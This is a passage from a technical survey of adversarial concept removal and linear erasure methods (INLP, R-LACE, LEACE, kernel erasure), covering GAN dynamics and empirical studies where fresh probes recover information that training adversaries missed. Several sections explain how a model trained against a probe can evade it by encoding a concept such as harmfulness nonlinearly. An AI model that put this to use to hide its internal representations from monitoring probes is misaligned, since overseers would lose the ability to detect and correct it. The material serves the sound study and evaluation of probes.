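Large GANs show signs of the same rotation. In *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), a convolutional network's losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fluctuated strongly under alternating updates. The losses became almost constant under consensus optimisation, which also penalises the size of both players' gradients. Mescheder and colleagues warn that this method can create new resting points that are not solutions of the game.

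They prefer a penalty on the discriminator alone, proportional to the squared gradient of its output with respect to its input. For a linear probe this gradient is *w*, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay, as in the toy game. Their GAN for all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection trained stably with the penalty but quickly collapsed to a few kinds of image without it.

They also prove that a GAN with this penalty converges if the learning rates are small enough and training starts close enough to an equilibrium. They assume, among other things, that the discriminator can detect any deviation of the generator from the real distribution. A limited probe may not be able to do this, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem that Arora and colleagues found.

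But a method can fail in the toy game and still work in practice. WGAN-GP, a popular variant that pushes the size of the discriminator's gradient towards a fixed nonzero value, never settles in the two-parameter game but generates good images. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may circle so close to the equilibrium that image quality isn't affected, or that it may settle into a different kind of equilibrium.

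### Letting the detector learn faster

Fully refitting a large discriminator before every generator step takes a lot of compute. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed an approximation that takes less. The two networks keep taking single steps but have separate learning rates. Both rates shrink during training, and the ratio of the generator's rate to the discriminator's goes to zero. Eventually the generator changes so slowly that the discriminator can stay near its optimum.

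Their theorem, which builds on a 1997 result by Vivek Borkar, guarantees convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither network can improve by a small change of its own. Its conditions include:

1. The gradients change smoothly with the parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks with ReLU units.
2. The learning rates shrink slowly enough for training to go on making progress, but fast enough for the noise from random batches to average out.
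3. For every fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a local optimum, and this optimum moves smoothly when the generator changes. The generator must also settle when the discriminator follows it in this way.
4. The parameters of both networks stay within finite bounds.

The toy game without a penalty violates the third condition, because its probe never settles. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate learning rates on their two-parameter GAN and saw no sign of convergence. Heusel and colleagues point out that weight decay can supply the missing optimum, as the penalty w²/2 does here. When the learning rates are of the same order, theory guarantees only that training repeatedly returns to a possibly very large region around the solution.

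In a small test, Heusel and colleagues looked for the saddle point of (1 + x²)(100 − y²), updating *x* to lower the value and *y* to raise it. Training diverged with a learning rate of 0.01 for both and converged slowly with 0.001 for both. It converged fastest with 0.0001 for *x* and 0.01 for *y*.

They then compared the best results on images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure they introduced, where lower is better. For one GAN architecture, separate learning rates lowered the distance from 21.4 to 12.5 on photographs of faces, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10. This distance is itself a limited detector, because it compares only the means and covariances of features from a fixed image classifier.

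The experiments also show that a network with a higher learning rate doesn't necessarily learn faster. In the runs on faces, the generator had the higher rate, 0.0005 against 0.00001 for the discriminator. Heusel and colleagues reply that the important factor is how much each network's steps disturb the other, which learning rates don't measure directly. For a refit probe, checking whether further fitting would still improve it is therefore better than comparing learning rates.

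Later work gives no single ratio that works for every game. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves that a finite ratio is enough for convergence near certain well-behaved equilibria. In a numerical example in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020), the players in a game with strong rotation converged fastest when one learned about 28 times as fast as the other. But *Simultaneous Transport Evolution for Minimax Equilibria on Measures* (2022) constructs a game in which the players cycle at every finite ratio and reach the equilibrium only when one always responds optimally to the other.

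### What a more capable model adds

Against a limited discriminator, more capacity gives the generator more ways to succeed without copying the real distribution perfectly, so a larger model may not come closer to the ideal equilibrium.

Arora and colleagues prove that a mixture of generators can fool a discriminator with *p* parameters, whatever the real distribution is. The number of generators needed grows roughly as p/ε², and each must be able to produce any single image almost exactly. They also show how to combine the mixture into one network, whose size grows roughly as p². At the resulting approximate equilibrium, the discriminator's near-optimal strategy is to output 1/2 every time.

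Backpropagation may not find this equilibrium. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five generators and five discriminators raised the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN with five times the parameters reached 7.34. Extra capacity helped, but both models remained far below the 11.24 that real images score.

Capacity matters in a different way for a model trained against a probe, because the model can move both classes. In the earlier arrangement, harmful activations sit at −1 and +1 and harmless ones at 0. To produce this, the model has to combine harmfulness with some other feature, for instance by placing long harmful texts at +1 and short ones at −1. To use the concept later, it has to undo the combination, such as by taking the absolute value. If the model could only rescale its single coordinate, it would have to set that coordinate to zero to close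 the gap, which would destroy the concept.

A capable model can thus keep a linear probe from detecting a concept either by dropping the concept or by encoding it nonlinearly. If the task needs the concept, the task loss favours nonlinear encoding. Capacity alone doesn't guarantee either outcome, since gradient descent also has to find the necessary weights. But a large model trained against a small probe has more capacity to encode the concept nonlinearly than a small model does.

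### Three ways for a probe to fail

When a probe performs at chance during such training, there are three explanations besides removal, and each calls for a different check.

The probe may be undertrained. In the toy game with the penalty, if the gap is 1 and the probe has taken a single step from zero to w = 0.1, its objective is 0.095, while the best weight would give 0.5. Training the probe further with the model's weights fixed exposes this problem. This check is reliable for linear probes because their fit is convex.

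The probe may also be out of date. If its weight is still 1 when the model has moved the gap to −1, it ranks the classes backwards. If the gap is close to zero when it is measured, the probe barely separates the classes and the concept looks absent, but the next steps may widen the gap again, as they did after step 16. To check for these problems, one can refit the probe on the current activations and repeat the measurement at several points in training rather than only at the end.

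Finally, the probe may be too weak for the way the model encodes the concept. Training the probe for more steps or refitting it more often won't help, because even the best probe in its class performs at chance. Only a detector from a larger class, with enough data to fit it, can find the remaining information about the concept.

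## 2018–2020: new classifiers recover what the training adversary could not

Researchers can check an adversary's result by freezing the encoder after training and fitting a new probe to its activations. Edwards and Storkey did not run this check for gender or race, and Xie and colleagues ran it with a probe weaker than their adversary. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups ran it with probes as strong as the adversary and usually recovered part of the concept.

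### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets while trying to hide the writer's race, gender or age. For the sentiment task, they deleted the emojis from each tweet and trained the network to predict whether those emojis were positive or negative. For the mention task, they deleted the names of other users and trained the network to predict whether the tweet had contained any.

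The race labels came from a corpus in which a program had estimated each author's race from location and vocabulary. Elazar and Goldberg kept only estimates with more than 80% confidence and used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. The labels for gender and for age (18–34 or 35 and over) came from 436 users whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. The researchers balanced the labels, so guessing is right 50% of the time for both the task and the concept.

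The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word, and its final state served as the activation. The task classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units. The adversary learned alongside the encoder through gradient reversal. Afterwards, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder, fitted a new probe with the adversary's architecture on the same training tweets, and tested it on the same development tweets.

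On the sentiment task, the training adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, while a fresh probe reached 56.0%. A fresh probe reached 64.5% on a model trained without an adversary, and a network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9%. Adversarial training had therefore removed more than half of the excess over guessing, although judging by the adversary's own score, it had removed all of it. On the mention task, the adversary ended within four points of 50%, but the fresh probe still predicted race with 63.1% accuracy.

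The type of classifier can't explain this gap, since the probe and the adversary had the same architecture. Of the three ways a probe can fail, that leaves undertraining and being out of date. Once the encoder is frozen, a network of the same kind can train for long enough to find the information that remains.

Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder and adversary had overfitted, removing all demographic information from the encodings of the training tweets without generalizing to other tweets. In that case, a fresh probe would fail on the training tweets. But when they fitted probes on 90% of these tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets from the race corpus not used in training, the probe reached 59.7%, higher than on the development set.

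### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

They then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways: more hidden units, a larger weight λ on the reversed gradient, and several adversaries with different random starting weights. The fresh probe kept its 300 units. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy was from 50%. The race column is for the sentiment task and the other two are for the mention task.

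| Adversary during training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One with 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One with 500 units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| One with 8,000 units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| One with 300 units, λ = 1.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| One with 300 units, λ = 5 | Task not learned | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Five with 300 units | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

The adversary's capacity had no consistent effect. The largest adversary worked better than the smaller ones for gender, but for age it left slightly more information than training without an adversary. Giving the adversary more weight made training unstable, and with a weight above 5 the network no longer learned its task. Using five adversaries at once lowered all three values, but with ten the network again failed to learn its task.

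They also tried two methods that resemble the refit regimes: resetting the adversary's weights at regular intervals, and training the adversary for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither improved on the other methods. But a reset adversary starts from random weights and has to catch up with an encoder that keeps changing, and training the adversary first helps only at the beginning. The theory requires training the adversary to its optimum before every encoder step, and they did not report trying this.

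In another experiment, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one race group and 20% from the other, and the proportions were reversed for the other sentiment. The fresh probe was trained on balanced tweets, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting sentiment. It scored 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one, and 58.6% with five. The larger adversaries all did worse than the 300-unit one, leaving the probe between 63.8% and 69.4%.

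Rare words may explain part of the remaining signal. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten probes and collected the tweets that at least nine of them classified correctly. These tweets contained less frequent words than tweets on which the probes were split. A rare word appears in few training batches, so the adversary has few chances to change how the network represents it.

### Whether the signal carries over to other people

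Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, asked whether the probes had found general signs of gender and age or quirks of one collection of tweets. They repeated the mention experiments and set aside 10,000 tweets by people who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the fresh probes reached 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on these tweets, low but significantly above chance.

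The researchers then applied the same probes, without refitting them, to other collections of text. Accuracy for gender ranged from 48.3% to 52.6% across tweets by 100 new authors, a second set of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy for age was about 50% on reviews and social media posts, but 55.1% on blogs.

Probes fitted to the encoder without an adversary generalized no better. They reached 67.9% for age on held-out authors from the original collection, but at most 51.0% on other data. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on correlations specific to that collection, and that the bias would not affect decisions about new samples. They also selected tweets for which ten probes had all confidently predicted the author's gender, and showed the clearest cases to 28 people. The readers' ratings of male and female authors did not differ significantly.

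This result undermines the claim that the network's activations reveal the gender and age of Twitter users in general. It doesn't change the fact that the training adversary failed on the same development tweets where the fresh probe succeeded. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as separate from the finding that adversarial training doesn't always remove a concept.

Their test also doesn't show whether a probe fitted to blogs would succeed. A fixed probe can fail on blogs because the boundary it learned from tweets is wrong there. They didn't retest race either, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found the largest signal. Race is unusually easy to predict in that corpus because the race labels were partly based on vocabulary, and the 166,000 unseen tweets came from the same corpus.

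### Why an adversary can't bound the remaining information

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* describes the same pattern in census records. The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted gender badly, but a fresh probe predicted it easily. On representations trained with the method of Xie and colleagues, a fresh probe was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the more common gender. The researchers copied the published architecture but concede that they may have accidentally built a stronger adversary.

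Their explanation uses the entropy argument from the ideal case. The adversary's average loss ℓ is never below H(Z | h), so

H(Z) − ℓ ≤ I(Z; h)

The adversary therefore gives only a lower bound on the information in the layer. Training the encoder to raise ℓ lowers this bound but does not necessarily reduce the information.

To force the information down, training needs an upper bound. The 2018 paper derives one in two steps. Let *x* be the input. Because the activation depends on the concept only through the input,

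I(Z; h) = I(x; h) − I(x; h | Z)

The last term equals H(x | Z) − H(x | h, Z). A decoder that reconstructs the input from the activation and the concept label has an average log loss of at least H(x | h, Z). Replacing this entropy with the decoder's loss gives

I(Z; h) ≤ I(x; h) − H(x | Z) + decoder loss

The middle term doesn't depend on the network, so training only has to lower the first and last terms, which it can do without an adversary. Compressing the activation lowers the first term, I(x; h), and requiring a good reconstruction lowers the last. Because the decoder receives the concept label, storing the concept in the activation adds to I(x; h) without improving the reconstruction.

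On the census records, this method lowered the fresh probe's accuracy from 88.8% to 77.6%, and was slightly more accurate on the income task than the adversarial method (84.2% against 83.1%). But 77.6% is ten points above guessing. The constant H(x | Z) is also unknown in practice, so researchers can't use the bound to calculate how many bits remain, and need a fresh probe here too.

### Hidden at one layer, readable at another

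Song and Shmatikov (2020), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, compared adversarial training with this information penalty on images, text and medical records. Their fresh probes had the same architecture as the adversary, two layers with 256 and 128 units. The table gives these probes' accuracy at the last hidden layer for four of the paper's seven datasets. "Guess" is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

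| Task | Concept to remove | Guess | No removal | Adversary | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Gender from a face | Identity, 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Age from a tweet | Author, 151 people | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | Not tested |

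The adversary often removed little information. It barely reduced the probe's accuracy at identifying who wrote a tweet, even though accuracy on the age task fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. The information penalty reduced the probe's accuracy on scenes nearly to chance, while task accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Song and Shmatikov conclude that these methods cannot suppress such attributes, which is too strong for the scene result.

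Increasing the adversarial weight didn't close the gap between the training adversary and the new probe. For identities and authors, it hurt task performance while the probe's accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same. For race, the probe's accuracy rose.

They also found that an ordinary fresh probe can underestimate how much information about the concept is left. Their "de-censoring" method first trains a separate network to predict the concept from the original inputs. It then fits an extra layer that maps the censored activations to this network's activations for the same inputs, and trains a probe on the result. This raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4% for race and from 12.6% to 19.7% for scenes. By the data processing inequality, the extra layer can't add information about the concept, so the ordinary probe must have missed some of what was already there.

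Hiding a concept at one layer also left it available at others. Song and Shmatikov used an adversary to hide identity at the fourth layer of the face network, which lowered performance on the gender task by less than 0.2 points. They then built an identity classifier on the third layer and trained it further on a small set of faces. It scored 6.7 points higher than a network trained from scratch on those faces. This training could also change the lower layers, so the test is less strict than a probe on frozen activations. Applying the adversary to the first layer mostly blocked this reuse, but lowered performance on the gender task by 1.7 points at half strength and 45 points at full strength.

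Adversarial training also needs examples of every value of the concept. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so an adversary would have had no racial differences to learn from. Probes on these networks still distinguished four races with about 61–62% accuracy, almost the same as for a network trained on all four.

### A wrong adversary and an uncertain adversary

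Another possible problem is the encoder's objective, which in standard adversarial training is to lower the probability that the adversary gives to the true label. Roy and Boddeti point out in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) that this can make the adversary wrong without making it uncertain.

In their example, the concept has three classes, and class 1 is the true one. One adversary gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another gives each class a third. Both assign about the same probability to the true class, so the standard objective scores them about the same. But the uneven probabilities contain information about the concept.

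With two equally common classes, for example, an adversary might always give the wrong class a probability of 0.9. Its loss would be 3.32 bits, far above the one bit for a fifty-fifty guess, so the standard objective favours this outcome. Yet reversing the adversary's answers would give the right class every time.

Roy and Boddeti instead train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output. In the two-class example, a fifty-fifty output has the maximum entropy, one bit. An output of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.47 bits, whichever class is the true one, so the encoder isn't rewarded for making the adversary confidently wrong. The encoder's objective doesn't use the concept labels, although the adversary is still trained on them.

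If the adversary is always at its optimum, the two objectives agree, because its average loss then equals its average entropy. The difference matters when the adversary lags behind the encoder, so the entropy objective should help less the more completely the probe is refit.

After training, Roy and Boddeti froze the encoder and fitted a new adversary. On photographs of 38 people under five directions of light, the new adversary identified the lighting with 57% accuracy after training with the standard objective and 40% with the entropy objective. The entropy objective removed more information, but 40% is still about twice the accuracy of guessing among five equally common directions. Accuracy for the person's identity was 89% with both objectives. On the Adult census records, the new adversary's accuracy for gender was only slightly lower with the entropy objective, at 65.5% compared with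 67.7%.

In one of their tests, complete removal was impossible. The task was to decide whether a picture from CIFAR-10 shows a living thing, and the concept to hide was which of ten classes it belongs to. They describe the ideal result as 100% accuracy on the task and 10% for the adversary. But if a layer perfectly separates the six classes of living things from the other four, a probe can name one class for each group and be right 20% of the time.

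### When full removal is affordable

The cost of removal depends on how closely the concept is tied to the task. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound on this cost for two classes. Let *b*₁ be the share of examples with the concept whose correct answer is "yes", and *b*₀ the share among examples without it. If the predictions are independent of the concept, then

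error with the concept + error without it ≥ | b₁ − b₀ |

In the proof, a predictor that is independent of the concept outputs "yes" at the same rate *r* in both groups. If the correct rate of "yes" answers in a group is *b*, at least a fraction |b − r| of the predictor's answers there must be wrong. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |b₁ − r| + |r − b₀|, which is at least |b₁ − b₀|.

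The bound applies to every predictor that uses a layer from which the concept is gone, whatever method removed it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts have the concept, and the correct task answer is "yes" for 450 of those and for 50 of the other 500, so the concept agrees with the answer 90% of the time. The predictor's error rates on the two groups must then add up to at least 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is at least 0.4 and accuracy is at most 60%.

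A predictor can reach this limit by predicting "yes" for 250 texts in each group. In the group with the concept, the correct answer is "yes" for 450 texts, so it misses 200 of them. In the group without the concept, the correct answer is "yes" for only 50 texts, so even if it finds them all, its other 200 "yes" predictions are wrong. That makes 400 errors in 1,000 texts. Repeating the concept as the answer would make only 100 errors, so removing the concept from the layer greatly reduces accuracy here.

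Removing only part of the concept reduces task accuracy less. Zhao and Gordon show that the sum of the two groups' error rates can fall by as much as the difference between the predictor's "yes" rates in the two groups. In the example, the error rates add up to 0.2 at 90% task accuracy, so the "yes" rates must differ by at least 0.6. Guessing the concept from the task answer is then right at least 80% of the time, and a linear probe can do as well if the answer comes from a linear function of the layer. At 100% task accuracy, the 80% minimum rises to 90%.

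If half of a chat model's requests are harmful and it must refuse exactly those, the harmfulness label and the correct refusal decision always match. A predictor that uses a layer with no information about harmfulness then cannot be right more than 50% of the time.

At the other extreme, the bound is zero when the correct answers are equally common in both groups. Elazar and Goldberg had balanced their main datasets in this way, so the theorem doesn't explain why their adversaries left so much information about the concept.

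Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult records, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000. Without an adversary, the share of predicted high earners differed by 18.9 points between men and women. An adversarial weight of 5 lowered the difference to 3.2 points and raised the overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A weight of 50 lowered the difference to 2.8 points but raised the error to 20.1%. At that weight, the error rates for men and women summed to 0.360, more than twice the theorem's minimum of 0.169. Much of the lost accuracy must therefore have other causes, such as training that removed useful information along with gender. Zhao and Gordon measured only the task predictions, not whether a fresh probe could still detect gender.

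Zhao, Chi and colleagues, in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2020), extend the analysis from task predictions to any attempt to recover the concept. They measure a detector's advantage as

| P(flagged | concept present) − P(flagged | concept absent) |

An advantage of 0 means the flags carry no information about the concept, and 1 means they reveal it completely. Unlike accuracy, this measure doesn't depend on how common the concept is. In the earlier example, where accuracy didn't reflect the remaining information, all the harmful texts are in one half of the texts and make up 40% of that half. Flagging that half catches every harmful text but only 37.5% of the harmless ones, which gives an advantage of 0.625.

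They also prove that if the remaining uncertainty H(Z | h) is *H* bits, any detector that sees only the activation has an error rate of at least

H / (2 log₂(6 / H))

For a balanced concept that is completely gone, *H* is one bit and the formula guarantees an error of at least 19%, although the true minimum is 50%. More seriously, nobody knows *H*, so in their experiments Zhao and colleagues substitute the loss of the best adversary they could train. That loss is never lower than *H*, so the calculated guarantee can be too high. If an undertrained adversary had a loss of one bit, the formula would seem to guarantee an error of at least 19%, even if a fresh probe made no errors.

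Adversarial training can still be the best available method. Zhao and colleagues compared it with other ways of hiding gender, age, education and ethnicity in census records and face photographs, and found that it gave the best balance between hiding these attributes and keeping the information that the task needed. Differential privacy, one of the alternatives, adds random noise to the data or to the training, and it either hid too little or destroyed much of the useful information. Among the adversarial methods, gradient reversal was more stable than the entropy objective at high weights.

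### Fresh probes on held-out data

Work from these years led to the rule that removal should be judged by fresh probes on held-out data, never by the training adversary. Elazar and Goldberg warn that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" without an external check. The model's weights have to stay fixed while the new probe trains, and the probe should be at least as strong as the adversary. The test examples should also come from people or sources absent from the probe's training data, because with a random split the probe can score well by using patterns that exist only in one collection.

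Even then, a failed probe is not proof of removal. From 2020, methods for linear erasure supplied a proof, but only for linear probes.

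## From 2020: removal proved against linear probes, and what nonlinear probes still read

To prove that linear probes could not recover a concept, researchers dropped adversarial training. They froze a trained network and computed a matrix that removes the concept from its activations.

### Deleting one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method fits a linear probe with weights *w* and then removes the part of every activation that lies along *w*:

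h ← h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

Afterwards w · h is zero for every activation, so the probe gives them all the same score. A new probe can often still find the concept in the projected activations, so the method repeats both steps until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

Here the probe is retrained from scratch in every round, but a projection replaces the model's gradient steps. Deleted directions stay deleted, so the process can't cycle as the toy game did. For a concept with two classes, each round removes one dimension.

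Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the projection, a linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, even though the words had been chosen by a linear measure of gender.

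The method needs many rounds because a probe's direction usually doesn't match the gap between the class means. Suppose harmful and harmless activations are equally common and have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both classes have independent normal noise, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The gap between the means is (2, 2). The best linear probe, *w* = (4, 1), relies more on the less noisy coordinate and is right 87% of the time. Removing the component along *w* shrinks the gap to (−0.35, 1.41), and a new probe is still right 65% of the time. A second round closes the gap but also deletes the only remaining dimension.

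Projecting along the gap itself closes it in one round and keeps the difference between the two coordinates. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one such projection with the 35 rounds for removing gender from word vectors. Linear probes failed about equally often after either method. The single projection changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but the 35 rounds did better on a test of stereotyped word associations. The single projection's results suggest that Ravfogel and colleagues' method produced many of the dozens to hundreds of directions they had inferred to encode gender.

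### The same game with a matrix as one player

Instead of deleting whichever direction the last probe used, one can search for the projection that harms the best probe most. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) sets this up as a game:

min_w max_P Σ loss( y_n, w · P h_n )

Here y_n is the label of the *n*th example and *P* is an orthogonal projection that deletes a fixed number of directions. Training alternates between adjusting the probe's parameters *w* to lower the loss and adjusting *P* to raise it. This resembles a generative adversarial network, with a single matrix in place of the generator.

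Gradient steps don't work well on projections directly, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, R-LACE, therefore searches a larger convex set: all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed number.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) connects this game to nullspace projection. Its method replaces each projection with a gradient step that makes the concept harder to recover, then refits the probe. If the loss and permitted edits are the same, this method has the same objective as R-LACE. Training a model against a refit linear probe is therefore a version of this game, except that the model can change its activations in ways that no single matrix could.

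### When no linear probe can beat a constant guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found in *LEACE* that removal succeeds against linear probes if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Success here means that no linear probe can reach a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as the log loss.

The proof has two directions. Suppose first that both classes have the mean μ. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality states that the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. A linear probe's average score in each class is w · μ + b, so its loss is at least

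p · loss(w · μ + b, 1) + (1 − p) · loss(w · μ + b, 0)

where *p* is the share of examples with the concept. This is the loss of a probe that gives every activation the constant score w · μ + b. Whatever the weights are, some constant guess does at least as well.

For the other direction, let the means be μ₁ with the concept and μ₀ without it. Start from the best constant guess under the log loss, which gives every example the probability *p*. The derivative of the average loss with respect to *w* at w = 0 is

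E[ (p − Z) h ] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where *Z* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. If the means differ, a small step of *w* towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so a linear probe can beat the constant guess. In the toy game with one coordinate, the only equilibrium was a gap of zero between the class means. The theorem extends this condition to any number of dimensions and classes.

The guarantee covers a linear probe's loss but not its accuracy, which can stay above chance after a successful LEACE edit, although minimising the log loss would not lead to such a probe. Suppose harmful activations are at 1 three quarters of the time and otherwise at −3, while harmless ones are at −1 three quarters of the time and otherwise at 3. Both means are zero, so minimising the log loss gives a linear probe with w = 0. But the rule "harmful if the activation is positive" is right 75% of the time.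 Ravfogel and colleagues had defined linear guarding by accuracy, which is a different requirement.

### The smallest sufficient edit

Many edits make the class means equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. Belrose and colleagues derive the one with the smallest mean squared change. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the gap, μ the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix. For two classes and an invertible Σ, their formula reduces to

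r(h) = h − δ [ v · (h − μ) ] / (v · δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ

The edit scores the activation along *v*, the direction of a least-squares probe, and subtracts a proportional multiple of δ, the original difference between the class means. The class means then differ by δ − δ(v · δ)/(v · δ), which is zero. Computing the edit requires only means and covariances, without training or an adversary.

For the earlier example, *v* is proportional to (4, 1). The table compares the three edits.

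| Edit | What remains of the activation (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | Nothing | 7.0 |
| One projection along the gap | x₁ − x₂ | 4.5 |
| LEACE | x₁ − x₂ | 3.6 |

The last two edits keep the same information, but LEACE leaves the activations closer to their original values. This matters when the later layers of a frozen network use the edited activations.

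Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model from 2018. Only LEACE brought linear gender prediction down to chance with a small change to the activations. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. After the LEACE edit, an existing classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often it recognised men and women in each profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

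But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. The edit equalises the average activations of men and women across all biographies, but the averages for male and female nurses, for example, may still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of this problem and fitted some of their probes within one profession at a time.

### Removing parts of speech from every layer

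Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to measure how much language models rely on a word's part of speech. They first edited one layer of BERT at a time. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removes 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360. Even after those twenty rounds, linear classifiers still did better than guessing the most common tag. Nullspace projection harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE harmed them most at layer 11, so using the cruder nullspace projection would have led researchers to the wrong layer.

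They then edited every layer of several LLaMA and Pythia models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the input to all later ones, so they fitted the edits in order:

1. Run the text up to the first layer and fit the LEACE edit there.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited activations through the layer.
3. Fit the next edit on the resulting activations, and continue to the last layer.

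Fitting the edits used about four million tokens, and testing them used another four million. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte (lower is better) for four of the seven models. SAL, an earlier method, also equalises the class means but doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
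| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Guessing tokens by frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. But the difference between SAL and LEACE shows how much of the damage can come from the edit rather than from the missing concept. LEACE may still cause some of this damage, since the layers were never trained on edited activations. The control with random directions doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of deleted dimensions but not how far the activations move.

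### Equal means with the concept intact

Linear erasure can succeed without removing anything. Let *a* and *z* be independent and each +1 or −1 with equal chance, let *z* be the concept, and let the activation be (a, a·z). This is the earlier case of two signs that agree or disagree. If *z* is +1, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If *z* is −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so every linear probe does no better than a constant guess. LEACE leaves these activations exactly as they are, because there is no gap to close. Yet the product of the two coordinates is

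a · (a·z) = a²z = z

so a probe that can multiply them makes no errors. The difference between the classes is in the covariance of the two coordinates, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

Equalising the covariances as well would not be enough in general. Add a second independent sign *b* and let the activation be (a, b, a·b·z). Both classes then have the same means and covariances, but the product of the three coordinates is again *z*. With enough coordinates, the concept can be encoded in a product of any length.

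A network can decode such an activation. In concept scrubbing, a layer could compute the product from its edited input and use it immediately. The next LEACE edit would remove the result only if a linear probe could read it from that layer's output.

### Protection against one nonlinear probe

A kernel can extend the linear game to some nonlinear probes. It is a function that measures the similarity of two activations, and it equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one for each activation, which the computer never has to write out. With a quadratic kernel, these features include products of coordinates, so a linear probe on the features could solve the example above.

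In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) played the game on such features, then trained a network to convert the erased features back into ordinary activations. They again removed gender from GloVe vectors. Before the removal, classifiers predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy with every kernel. The table shows how accurately new classifiers predicted it afterwards.

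| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel and settings | Same kernel, different settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | – | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 97% |

The protection often failed when only the kernel's settings changed. Against the small network, nonlinear erasure worked no better than linear erasure, and combining several kernels didn't help. Part of the failure may come from the conversion back to ordinary activations, since even classifiers with the same kernel often stayed above 50%. But the conversion can't explain the jump from 59% to 98% with polynomial kernels, because both classifiers read activations produced in the same way.

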